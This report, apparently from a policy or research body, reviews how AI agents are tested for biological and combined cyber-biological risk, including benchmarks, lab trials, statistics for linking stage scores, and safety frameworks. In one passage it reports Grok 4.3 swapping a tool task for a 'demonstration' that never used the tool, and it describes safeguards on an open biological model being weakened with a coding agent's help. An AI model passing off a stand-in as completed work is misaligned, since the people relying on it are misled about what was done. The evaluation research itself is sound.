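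Some of the drop came from content filters and from several models refusing the scenarios, which were written to carry some risk. But models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The scenario questions were different questions, not the plain ones with a story added, so they may have been harder. For that reason, Lee and colleagues are cautious about concluding that agents know what the tools do but struggle to apply that knowledge.

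In the test of operation, the agents used two tools, one that scores changes to a protein and one that designs new proteins. Each agent had ten attempts at each version of a task. With the scoring tool, it had to reproduce a calculation from a published paper whose results tables the researchers had removed. With the design tool, it had to produce a protein that met a few basic requirements, such as the right length. One version started from a fluorescent protein that biologists commonly use as a marker.

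Most of the agents that attempted these tasks could do them, but not every time. Failed attempts often followed a sensible plan but contained one mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly produced proteins of the wrong length because it overlooked gaps in the file describing the original protein. GPT-5.5 sometimes submitted a sequence that began with the wrong building block, even though the error was visible in its own output. Grok 4.3 often gave up on the design tool when it found that the computer had no graphics processor, although the instructions had said the tool didn't need one. It substituted a "demonstration" that never used the tool.

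Lee and colleagues think a person watching the agent could have caught many of these errors, even without knowing the tool. If so, the results understate what a person and an agent could do together. But the study had no human baseline, so it doesn't show how much an agent would help a novice or whether an expert would have made fewer mistakes.

Lee and colleagues wrote several versions of each prompt, with increasing amounts of biological detail. They expected the extra detail to help, and it did on the simpler design task, but on a more complicated protein, agents did worse as the detail increased. The data agents needed for that protein was spread over two public databases, and their most common error was to use only one. The researchers suspect that the added detail drew agents' attention to the first database and away from the second. In a combined test, an agent that brings files out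 of a cyber stage would also have to notice that its data was incomplete, without being told how many sources there should be.

The scores measure whether agents can operate the software, not whether the proteins would work. The researchers made nothing in a laboratory, and they told the agents that the design task was a demonstration so that the agents wouldn't attempt the long filtering process that real protein design needs.

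### Drawing conclusions from experimental data

The tests above mostly leave out the skill of interpreting measurements, such as those in a chart of yeast growth. *BioSecBench-Function*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues, tests this skill directly with 111 tasks, each built from a published study. The agent receives experimental data and must draw a conclusion about biological function, and a program compares its answer with one derived from the same data. This solves the problem of the reference answer, but only for questions that have a single checkable answer.

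The study tested 22 combinations of model and scaffold. On average, they were right in 37.6% of the attempts they made. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code scaffold, was right in 50.3%. Counting refusals as failures lowers its score to 42.3% and puts Grok 4.6 first with 44.1%. The scaffold mattered, as it did in cyber tests, since Opus 5 scored 43% in a different one.

Most of the errors that Wang and colleagues describe are errors of judgement. In one task, the agent had to decide whether to reject a candidate antibody treatment. Three measurements agreed, but a fourth, made by a different method, contradicted them, so the right answer was to wait for another experiment. Opus 5 rejected the candidate in all eight attempts, often after naming the missing experiment. Only GPT-5.6 Luna, which had the lowest scores overall, consistently chose to wait.

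In another task, the precision of the measurements varied more than a hundredfold. Agents that accounted for each measurement's error got the right answer, while others applied one cut-off to all the measurements and mistook noise for a real effect. An agent in a combined test could easily make this kind of mistake and still report a confident conclusion.

The benchmark is hard by design because Wang and colleagues chose tasks from areas where they had already seen agents fail. A 50% score therefore does not mean that agents misread half of all biological data. LatchBio, a San Francisco company, built the benchmark and ran the tests, and results from an independent group would make the ranking more trustworthy. The individual examples of failure are persuasive, but they don't show how common each error is because the researchers picked which runs to inspect.

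### Novices and robots in the laboratory

A person using AI in a laboratory has to carry out its advice by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much that advice helps. The trial recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Everyone could use the internet, but only half could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model a laboratory workflow for producing a virus. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no protocols or technical guidance.

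The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They estimate that, at the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Finding no difference is therefore weak evidence that there was none, though it does count against a very large effect.

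Measures of partial progress favour AI slightly. In growing cells, the easiest of the three core tasks, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without it. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that pools the tasks estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit. Hong and colleagues added that analysis after the main result.

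The participants' records may help explain why high benchmark scores did not carry over. In one task, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and reagents from a stock list, and the models often gave them wrong ones. Participants with AI submitted their first request sooner than those without it, but were about as likely to get it wrong. An expert might have spotted the bad advice, but novices often can't, and they may not know what to ask. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

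The trial was otherwise careful. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell AI models, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design. A larger limitation is that the models dated from mid-2025, with GPT-5 available only for the last part of the trial, while the agents in the tests above are much newer. Hong and colleagues also warn against applying their estimate to systems that automate laboratory work.

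OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks built such a system. They connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory and asked it to make a protein more cheaply, using the contents of cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 proposed experiments, the laboratory's machines ran them, and the measurements went back to the model for the next round. R&D World reports that the system ran 36,000 experiments over six months with minimal human involvement. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the companies' paper, reports a 40% lower cost than the previous best and a 27% increase in the amount of protein per litre.

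This result contrasts sharply with the novice trial's, but the two studies tested different things. Hong and colleagues examined whether AI advice can make up for a person's lack of skill at the bench. OpenAI and Ginkgo removed the need for that skill by having machines do the handling. They also started with a working process and had thousands of attempts to improve one number, whereas the novices had eight weeks to get an unfamiliar procedure to work at all. Both results could still hold as models improve, because an agent might run an automated laboratory well and still teach pipetting poorly.

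Both companies had a stake in the result, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations of the work significant. The 40% figure compares GPT-5's result with the previous best method, not with what scientists could have done with the same machines in the same six months, so it doesn't measure uplift. It is also weak evidence of how the system would do on a problem without a quick, cheap measurement. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes repeated experimentation as the bottleneck that automated laboratories remove, and the chosen problem suited that approach.

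The project included a handover from model to laboratory that testers could score. GPT-5 had to write each experiment in a fixed format, and software checked that the design was complete before the laboratory ran it. A combined test with harmless materials could record how many of an agent's designs pass such a check, separately from how well the experiments turn out.

### Which questions still separate models

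Biology benchmarks have become too easy for the best models, as capture-the-flag tasks have. Ho and Berg found that this had happened to most published biology benchmarks by June 2025, with the Virology Capabilities Test as the main exception. The best models have since outscored all the experts on that test, so the experts' scores are no longer a useful comparison. The test can still rank models against each other, because even GPT-5.5 missed almost half of the marks. The robot task in ABC-Bench can no longer show which of the top two models is better, because both scored perfectly in every run.

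An overall score hides which questions are still doing any work. Item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams, examines them one at a time. It starts from a table of which models answered which questions correctly and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, both on the same scale. In a common version, the chance of a right answer is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

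where θ is the model's ability and b the question's difficulty. The value c is the chance of guessing correctly, and a, called the discrimination, describes how sharply the question separates models just below its difficulty from those just above it.

In an invented example, two models have abilities of 3 and 4, and the questions have a discrimination of 1 and no chance of a lucky guess. On an easy question with a difficulty of 0, the models succeed 95% and 98% of the time, so testers would need a great many attempts to tell them apart. On a question with a difficulty of 3.5, they succeed 38% and 62% of the time. At a difficulty of 7, they succeed only 2% and 5% of the time, and the question is again almost useless for comparing them. Raising the discrimination to 2 changes the success rates on the middle question to 27% and 73%, which widens the gap between the models.

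The method can save a lot of testing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies it to 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and reports that 1 to 3% of the questions are enough to predict how a model will perform.

In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND report published in August 2026, Ellison, Lee and colleagues applied item response theory to biology benchmarks. They found that many tasks no longer provide information about current models, but that a set they call the "discriminating frontier" still separates stronger models from weaker ones. Recent models have made most of their gains on difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk.

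A flat average can be misleading because, if most of a benchmark is too easy, a new model can improve a great deal on the few hard questions while its total barely moves. Item response theory can show that a question is hard for models, but not why, or whether the skill would help anyone cause harm. The link to risk depends on how the researchers classified the tasks, and is less certain than the statistics. Refusals can also skew the difficulty estimates, because a question that models decline to answer will look hard if testers count refusals as wrong answers.

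The method needs a lot of data, which would make it hard to use on a combined suite. It gives a detailed picture when applied to thousands of short questions and nearly 200 models. ABC-Bench has only three tasks and eight models, far too few to estimate difficulty and discrimination with any confidence, and linked tasks would cost more to run than the ones in ABC-Bench. A new suite would probably have to start with rough difficulty ratings from experts and correct them as results accumulate.

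### What the testers supply

All these evaluations start with something the agent or person being tested didn't have to obtain, such as a data file or a working laboratory.

| Evaluation | What the testers supplied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Questions and images | Practical knowledge |
| ABC-Bench | Task instructions, software and a robot simulator | Design and programming |
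| Lee and colleagues' tool tests | Tools already downloaded, with the software they need | Operating the tools |
| BioSecBench-Function | Published experimental data | Drawing conclusions |
| Hong and colleagues' trial | An equipped laboratory and a stock of materials | Laboratory work by novices |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo's experiments | An automated laboratory | Planning and improving experiments |

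There are small exceptions. Some of RAND's agents had to fetch reference data about a protein, and Hong and colleagues' participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. But the databases were public and the materials were in the building, so neither task tested the ability to gain access to something protected or to buy equipment without drawing attention.

Testers have sensible reasons for working this way. If agents had to find their own data, some would start with better data than others, which would make their scores hard to compare. Letting a test subject acquire sensitive materials would also be dangerous and often illegal. Lee and colleagues and Hong and colleagues both say they left out the set-up, and Lee and colleagues suggest testing it in future, at least for software.

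How much this omission matters for risk is disputed. Ho and Berg cite virologists who consider a well-equipped laboratory expensive, hard to run and difficult to acquire unnoticed. On that view, tests that begin inside the laboratory skip one of the main obstacles. Others reply that many people already have access to such a laboratory through their work. That reply applies to the insiders the applicant in *Cyber capabilities to biological harm* is worried about, so for them the supplied laboratory may be a fair starting point.

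For a combined test, the supplied data matters at least as much as the supplied laboratory. BioSecBench-Function gives the agent a relevant dataset that contains enough to reach the answer. After a cyber stage, an agent would have to choose its own data. Wang and colleagues found that agents skipped basic quality checks even on data that biologists had selected for them, and RAND's agents overlooked a second public database. Both findings suggest that scores would fall if agents had to collect their own data, but neither study measured by how much.

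## Whether separate results can stand in for a combined test

Testers already have separate cyber and biological scores for many models. A joint score would require a new and expensive kind of test. The separate scores are enough unless three things are true: some serious pathways require both kinds of skill, the separate scores don't determine how often an agent would complete a whole pathway, and knowing the joint result would change someone's decision.

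### Pathways that need both skills

The applicant behind the forum proposal assumes that some pathways need both cyber and biology skills, at least for insiders. The closest thing to a published argument for this is GovAI's analysis of coding agents, by Luca Righetti, Kamile Lukosiute and James Black. Biosecurity researchers used to distinguish between the risk that language models would make existing knowledge easier for novices to use and the risk that specialised biological models would let experts do things they previously couldn't. Righetti and his co-authors argue that agents blur this distinction because they can run a biological model for someone. An agent could also help someone alter a biological model to disable its safeguards, or help build a new model for a narrow harmful purpose.

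In a small case study, Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, weakened a safeguard in an openly available biological model over a weekend with a coding agent's help. The authors think this result adds little risk in itself, since other public models already perform better. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much time the agent saved.

Disabling an open model's safeguards takes machine-learning engineering. Anyone may download the model and change it, so this involves no unauthorised access, and a cyber evaluation wouldn't measure the skill. GovAI's analysis is therefore a good reason to test agents and biological models together, but it only indirectly supports testing cyber operations and biology together.

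The paper's recommendations provide the indirect support. Because safeguards inside a model are fragile, Righetti and colleagues want developers to verify who uses the most powerful biological models, and want tighter control over the most sensitive datasets. These controls are only as good as the computer security behind them, so if developers and governments adopt them widely, biosecurity will depend more on cybersecurity than it does now. Righetti and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it seems to follow.

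They are also unsure how much an agent's coding skill would achieve. They estimate that AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein shapes, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices. The public collection of protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades to assemble. If such data is the main constraint, an agent that writes excellent code may still make little progress. They think data may well be a strong constraint, but that this probably varies from one biological problem to another.

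The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, similarly warns that combining agents with biological tools may create capabilities "not readily apparent when either is evaluated in isolation", and recommends evaluating them in combination. The brief draws on conversations with experts, many of them at the Forum's member companies, and reports no measurements of its own. Like GovAI's analysis, it concerns agents and biological tools, so it has limited bearing on cyber skill.

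Others think that materials and laboratory work remain the main barrier. In CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno, an intern at the Washington think tank, argues that each actor already has some of the resources needed to cause harm, and that AI can add some of what's missing. A model can give good advice about laboratory work, but it can't supply the materials or do the physical experiments. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. He contrasts it with the novice trial, which found no significant effect on the laboratory work itself, though the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

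If laboratory work is what stops an actor, cyber skill doesn't help much, and a high score on a combined test would be a poor guide to danger. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* supports part of this view, arguing that people often overlook the hands-on knowledge biological work requires. It adds that laboratory automation and more interactive kinds of AI training might weaken this barrier.

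The laboratory barrier mainly protects against novices. Musheno himself says that AI may strengthen what a well-equipped laboratory or a technically capable insider already has. A trained biologist with a laboratory and supplies may be held back more by a lack of permission than by a lack of technique, and cyber skill could remove that obstacle. But insiders need less hacking the more access they already have, which the forum proposal doesn't address. Someone with legitimate access to both the network and the instruments might need hardly any hacking. A combined test is most relevant to someone who has the biological training and the laboratory but not the digital access. Nobody has published an estimate of how many such people there are or how many would want to do harm.

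The dispute also concerns motive. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* includes interviews with several researchers who disagree about how much skill matters. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says most people don't want to commit terrorism, and the article adds that those who do rarely have the expertise. On this view, AI is worrying because it could give skill to people who already have the motive. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out that having skill doesn't necessarily make someone want to use it. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare.

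That record is somewhat reassuring about insiders, since many trained people have had the opportunity for decades. It is less reassuring about the worst cases, because a pathway that very few people would attempt could still matter if the harm were large enough. According to the same article, most evaluations test whether a model can guide someone through design and production. Jasper Götting of SecureBio says in the article that the operational side is "a little less well understood". This also suggests a gap in testing, but mostly in planning and logistics, only some of which involves breaking into computers.

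There is therefore little published evidence for pathways that need both cyber and biological skills. GovAI, the Frontier Model Forum and Transformer each identify something that current biological tests leave out, but none of these gaps is mainly about cyber skill. Open publications may never settle the question, because publishing the details could help attackers. A government body that can examine such pathways in private is in a much better position to judge.

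### From stage scores to the whole

Whether separate scores determine the joint result is easier to settle. Take a pathway with four stages, on which an agent has separately scored 90%, 80%, 50% and 60%. (The numbers are invented, and the stages could be any harmless tasks.) If success at one stage makes success at another neither more nor less likely, the stages are independent, and the rate for the whole is the product:

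0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216

But the separate scores don't show whether the stages are independent. Failures may share a cause, such as a bad start that uses up the agent's budget, and then they tend to occur in the same runs. In the extreme case, every run that passes the hardest stage also passes the others, and the agent completes the pathway 50% of the time. If failures instead occur in different runs, the agent might never complete the pathway, because the failure rates of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% add up to 120%, enough for every run to fail at least one stage.

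The same reasoning gives limits for any number of stages n with success rates p₁ to pₙ:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(whole) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

With only the 90% and 80% stages, the limits would be 70% and 80%, so a combined test would add little information. With all four stages, the limits are 0% and 50%.

If the agent can try the third stage three times, and the tries are independent, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, which raises the success rate for the whole pathway from 21.6% to 37.8%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes the chance of at least one success from the chance that all the attempts succeed, which here is 12.5%. A test that allows a single attempt may understate the danger from an attacker who can keep trying, because that attacker needs only one success.

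The framework also emphasises that tasks differ in difficulty, which strongly affects how much repeated attempts help. The 50% rate might be an average over ten practice tasks, five that the agent always solves and five that it never solves. Extra attempts would then make no difference, and the overall rate would stay at 21.6%.

Even the limits can be wrong, because they assume that an agent does as well at each stage of a linked run as it did in the separate tests. In the yeast example, the agent scored 60% for getting the table and 80% for reading a clean copy, so the limits for the linked rate were 40% and 60%. The actual rate was 36%, because the agent did worse with the material it had collected itself.

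Multiplying the success rates for each stage gives the right answer if each rate comes from runs that passed the earlier stages. In the yeast example, the agent obtained the table in 60% of runs and succeeded in 60% of those, for an overall success rate of 36%. However, a tester who supplies clean inputs measures a different rate.

The limits also fail if the agent can skip a stage. In the four-stage pathway, an agent that found a way around the third stage would no longer be limited to 50%. If the other stages were independent, it would complete the pathway 43.2% of the time. Similarly, in the yeast example, the agent could still guess in the 40 runs where it never gets the table, and it would be right in about 10 of them. A tester who looked only at the final answer would count about 46 successes in 100 runs, ten more than the linked rate implies.

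| Assumption about the four stages | Success on the whole |
|---|---|
| Independent | 21.6% |
| Failures overlap as much as possible | 50% |
| Failures overlap as little as possible | 0% |
| Independent, with three independent tries at the third stage | 37.8% |
| Independent, but the agent can skip the third stage | 43.2% |
| Independent, but the fourth stage drops to 30% on the agent's own material | 10.8% |

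Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the multiplication on real agents. They used ten tasks, mostly from a benchmark for general AI assistants, in which each part depended on the one before. For each task, they ran the agent 100 times from start to finish and 100 times on each stage. They started each stage from an actual run that had passed the previous one, so the inputs weren't artificially clean.

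When the researchers counted a full run as a success only if the agent passed every stage in order, the product matched the true rate, within the margin of error, on nine of the ten tasks. When they counted any run with the right final answer, the product was too low on seven of the ten, because agents had reached the answer by routes that the stages didn't cover. The tasks involved neither hacking nor biology, and the models (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5) are old. But newer agents are probably better at finding unexpected routes (the Astra models devised their own experiments in AISI's hardest range), so this error may well have grown.

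Starting each stage from a real run would also solve the clean-input problem in a combined test. But testers would have to run the agent through the cyber stages and save whatever it retrieved, which is most of the work of running the combined test.

Repeated failure is just as hard to interpret, because whether it means the whole pathway is out of reach depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. A developer might run an agent ten times on each of four stages and see it fail every time. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many attempts the agent could then make before its chance of completing the pathway might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the limit is 169 attempts, or 185 with a more exact calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit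 is ten.

A hypothetical example shows why the gap is so large. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of passing each of four stages on each attempt, and can make 100 attempts in total across the stages. If every failure sends it back to the start, it completes the pathway less than 1% of the time. If it never loses progress, it needs only four successes in 100 attempts and completes the pathway more than 99% of the time. A pathway that combines cyber and biological stages probably falls between these two cases. An agent that loses access to a server may have to start again, but once it has saved a file, it can attempt the biological stage as often as its budget allows.

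These guarantees hold only if the agent can't skip a stage or take another route, and if it performs no better in actual use than it did from the starting points the testers prepared. They also fail if the results of different attempts share a hidden cause. For example, if the same hidden condition determines whether an agent passes each of two stages, and it passes each 10% of the time, it completes both 10% of the time, not the 1% predicted by multiplying the scores. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the stage tests alone can't show whether these conditions hold.

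### The price of testing the whole

Running the whole pathway avoids these assumptions, but a small number of runs gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the true rate is 21.6%, the figure obtained by multiplying the separate scores, ten runs will produce no success about 9% of the time. If ten runs all fail, the true rate could still be as high as 26% (at one-sided 95% confidence), so testers couldn't rule out 21.6%. Two successes in ten would be compatible with any rate from about 3% to 56%, a range no narrower than the limits from the separate scores.

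With about 100 runs, testers could estimate a rate of 21.6% to within eight percentage points. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, they would need 59 runs without a success, and to show that it is below 1%, they would need 299.

Repeated runs may be affordable for pathways that run entirely on computers. GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 per run on AISI's Zero Energy range. At that rate, 59 runs would cost about $10,000 and 299 runs about $50,000. Building such a range is likely to cost far more than the runs. Repeated runs would be less practical if a stage took place in a real laboratory, because each run would use up materials and could take days.

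Stage tests have a clear advantage when success is rare. If an agent passes each of four independent stages 20% of the time, it completes the full pathway 0.16% of the time, and 100 full runs would most likely produce no successes. A hundred runs of each stage would produce about 20 successes per stage, enough for a rough estimate. Højmark and colleagues prove that, when every stage is necessary, multiplying stage rates gives a less variable estimate than the same number of full runs. The benefit is small at higher success rates. For the pathway with a 21.6% rate, the margin of error would be about six percentage points with 100 runs of each stage, compared with about eight with 100 full runs.

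Testers therefore have to choose between multiplying the separate success rates, which gives a precise estimate that may be biased, and running the full pathway, which gives an unbiased but imprecise one. They can reduce the problem by using some full runs to check whether the multiplied estimate is roughly right. Partial-credit scoring can also recover some information from the runs that fail.

### Decisions a joint result could change

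A better estimate is worth producing only if someone would act on it. It is uncertain whether anyone would, because developers' safety frameworks set separate thresholds for biological and cyber capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, as an example. Its biological threshold covers a model that enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon, or that helps design a substantially more damaging one. Its cyber threshold covers the automation of powerful attacks that could cause critical damage. Each threshold has its own list of evaluations.

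Under a literal reading, a model could help with both the biology and the intrusion and still stay below these two thresholds. An insider with a biology degree has more than introductory experience and may not need a new design, and an intrusion that only copies a file causes no critical damage. G42 might well read its framework more broadly, since the harm at the end of the pathway would be biological, and other companies' frameworks may leave more room to do so.

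The European Union's Code of Practice (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also separates the domains. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), it names four categories of risk that need particular attention, with cyber offence in one and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in another. CSET explains that providers must define measurable risk tiers in advance, based on what a model can do, and should release a model only when every systemic risk is acceptable. Providers decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable.

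The Code is more flexible than a fixed list of thresholds because it also requires providers to look for other risks to public health and security. A provider could identify a pathway that combines cyber and biological stages as a separate risk. It would then need a tier for that risk, and a combined test would be an obvious way to measure the risk.

Even with such a tier, the joint result would matter only for some models. Suppose a developer adds safeguards if an agent can complete a four-stage pathway in more than 10% of runs. An agent that scores 98% on every stage must complete at least 92% of runs, provided its scores carry over to linked runs, so the developer should add safeguards without waiting for a combined test. An agent that scores 5% on a stage it can't skip or repeat will complete at most 5%, so the developer doesn't need to add them. The agent with scores of 90%, 80%, 50%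 and 60% does need a combined test, because its true rate could be above or below 10%.

Cyber agents may soon leave this middle range, at least on undefended networks. Once an agent passes the cyber stages nearly every time, its success rate on the full pathway is close to its rate on the biological stages, and the main unknown is how well it uses the material it has collected. A short test of the handover could measure this and would cost much less than testing the full pathway.

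The value of a combined test also depends on the model's safeguards. If strong safeguards cover both domains, the model should decline both the cyber and the biological stages, so learning that it could have completed them in sequence gives the developer little reason to act differently. But the safeguards might still miss a chain of steps that each look ordinary. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the warning signs of misuse by agents may be spread across tool calls, code and data access. Testers could check for this by running a harmless combined task with the safeguards switched on, though this would test the safeguards rather than the model's capability.

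A joint result is more useful when only one domain has strong safeguards. A developer might protect a model heavily against biological misuse but lightly against cyber misuse, because its cyber score fell below the threshold. A combined test could show that this moderate cyber skill is enough for one pathway, which would be a reason to strengthen the cyber safeguards. Even if the biological safeguards stopped the model at the later stages, a person could complete those stages unaided or with a different model, and a joint score for one model would not capture that.

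Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, can't count on safeguards in either domain. The Nuclear Threat Initiative considers such safeguards unlikely to be robust enough to prevent misuse, and GovAI's case study supports this view. Developers also can't take back a model once people have copied it, so a joint result is most useful before release, when they can still withhold the model. The result may soon become outdated, because other people can give the model better tools or train it further. If the model is already strong in both domains, the separate scores should be worrying enough to delay the release.

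It is less clear that anyone would have to act on a joint result. Harvard's Belfer Center describes company frameworks as useful but unstandardised and vulnerable to competitive pressure. It also notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal rules that require review before deployment or empower an authority to stop it. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that the temporary loss of public access to Anthropic's Fable model exposed how little infrastructure exists for making such decisions deliberately. SecureBio expects biological risk to be harder to measure than cyber risk, which would make an improvised decision more dangerous.

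Besides informing release decisions, a combined test could help governments choose safeguards. Musheno recommends aiming safeguards at the barrier that AI is weakening, and a combined test that scores each stage could help identify that barrier. But some safeguards are worth having whatever the test shows. GovAI recommends mandatory screening of DNA orders and oversight of remotely operated laboratories, because both apply where digital work becomes physical and are harder for an agent to get around. If a government already intends to strengthen these safeguards, a combined test would mainly show it how urgent the work is.

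## From a threat model to a set of tasks

Testers choose the tasks late in the design of a combined test. *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), the work plan of a group of biological evaluators run by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), points out that no biological evaluation measures risk directly. To argue that a score implies a change in risk, testers need a threat model and evidence that the tested skill would remove an obstacle on the threat model's pathway or make the harm worse.

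### The actor, the resources and the starting access

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, includes sample wording for a threat model. The actor is a small group whose members have at most an undergraduate degree in a scientific or technical subject and about $15,000 to spend. The sample text assumes that specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for such people, so expert advice on technique that they could follow would be worrying. The corresponding test is whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Because the reasoning is explicit, readers can identify which assumption they dispute. Someone who thinks a lack of materials would stop the group first, for example, will care less about the troubleshooting score.

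For a combined test, testers would have to state the actor's skill separately for each field, because a person can be strong in one and weak in the other. They would also have to state the actor's starting access, which the sample text leaves out. The insider in the forum proposal starts with a login and perhaps a laboratory bench, and so needs fewer of the cyber stages than an outsider, who starts with neither.

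An obstacle that stops one type of actor can fail to stop another. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises a RAND report that compared types of actor across the steps of a pathway. Limits on materials and information might stop an individual with few resources, but a state or a well-funded group might get past them. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) similarly distinguishes less skilled actors obtaining medium-impact weapons from highly skilled actors obtaining high-impact ones. However, Meta uses the same evaluations for both outcomes, and a score that is informative about the first may be of little use for assessing the second.

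*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also considers how easily people can get the model and whether anyone can physically carry out its output. It uses these two factors to sort AI capabilities into tiers of risk, which it presents as a guide for governance, not a validated scoring system. The same caution applies to every threat model mentioned here, all of which record expert judgement in a form that other experts can dispute.

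### Dividing the pathway into stages

Cybersecurity's well-established method for this is the kill chain, which lists in order the steps an attacker must take. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises companies to begin with the most severe outcomes, write scenarios that specify the actor, techniques, stages and likely damage, and then look for bottlenecks that AI could ease. The Forum also suggests linking each threat model explicitly to particular evaluations and revising it as attackers change their methods. Companies that investigate real break-ins publish their findings, so testers can check whether a supposed stage occurs in real attacks.

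Biology offers far fewer cases to check against. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues note in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (2025) that, as far as they know, nobody who builds these benchmarks has planned or carried out a biological attack. Benchmark builders therefore reason from past cases and by deduction, and an actor with stronger motives might find a route they missed.

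Ackerman and colleagues also began with a chain, and asked ten biosecurity experts to criticise it. The experts' comments showed that the process often loops back and that actors can take alternative routes, so the researchers now call their structure a schema. The difference matters for a combined suite because multiplying the success rates of stages assumes that every stage is necessary, and some stages in a schema are not. Ackerman and colleagues' experts labelled each task as essential or preferred, and recorded whether it applied to every pathway or only some. Designers of a combined suite could do the same, and could also record whether an actor who fails a stage can try it again.

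A stage also has to end in something testers can check and pass on, such as a file, a measurement or a decision. "Understand the network" is too vague to be a stage, but "list the machines on the network" would do. If the first of two neighbouring stages produces no such output, it is simpler to treat them as one.

### From threat categories to test items

The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework is the most detailed published account of how to turn a threat model into test items. Its pilot version covers only bacterial threats. The framework has five levels, which the table illustrates with a harmless example, opening a bakery.

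| Level | Number in the pilot | Bakery example |
|---|---|---|
| Category | 9 | Making the bread |
| Element | 27 | Preparing the dough |
| Task | 117 | Choosing a flour |
| Query | 1,361 | Which flours suit a slow rise? |
| Prompt | 1,010 | The exact wording given to the model |

The ten experts who reviewed the schema also proposed the tasks. They rated how much a language model could help with each one, from "none" to "extensive", to identify which stages AI could change. Seven experts and eight people with little or no biological training then wrote the queries, because novices and specialists ask different questions. At least three people worked on every task, and five on those where the experts expected AI to help most.

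The ratings were a sensible way to direct effort, and Ackerman and colleagues don't treat them as definitive. But a task that the experts underrated received fewer questions, so the benchmark was less likely to reveal the mistake. The experts also rated tasks for language models in general, and ratings for agents may differ. The Frontier Model Forum expects agents to coordinate several biological tools across a workflow, from planning an experiment to improving on its results. Lee and colleagues tested one such stage, in which the agent has to run a tool as well as recommend it. Experts who rate the stages of a combined pathway should therefore specify the type of system they have in mind and repeat the ratings when systems change.

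The writers produced 2,991 queries. The researchers kept fewer than half, after removing those that anyone could easily answer without AI, merging duplicates and setting aside questions that applied to terrorism in general. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes the final step. The researchers collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts by asking people to write them online, by red-teaming and by searching existing benchmarks. After removing duplicates, checking quality and assessing whether each prompt could reveal uplift, they had 1,010. The full list of tasks is available only to vetted users because the tasks, listed in order, might serve as a plan for an attack.

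The framework includes practical matters outside biology, which earlier benchmarks had neglected. But the researchers told their experts to leave out any task that was equally relevant to other kinds of attack, and they reserved the general queries for other safety benchmarks. Breaking into a computer network is among the most general skills an attacker can have, so this rule would probably move a cyber stage to a separate security benchmark, even if the experts thought it essential to the biological pathway. The rule makes sense for a test meant to isolate biological risk, but a combined suite would need a different one, such as keeping any general task whose result a biological stage uses.

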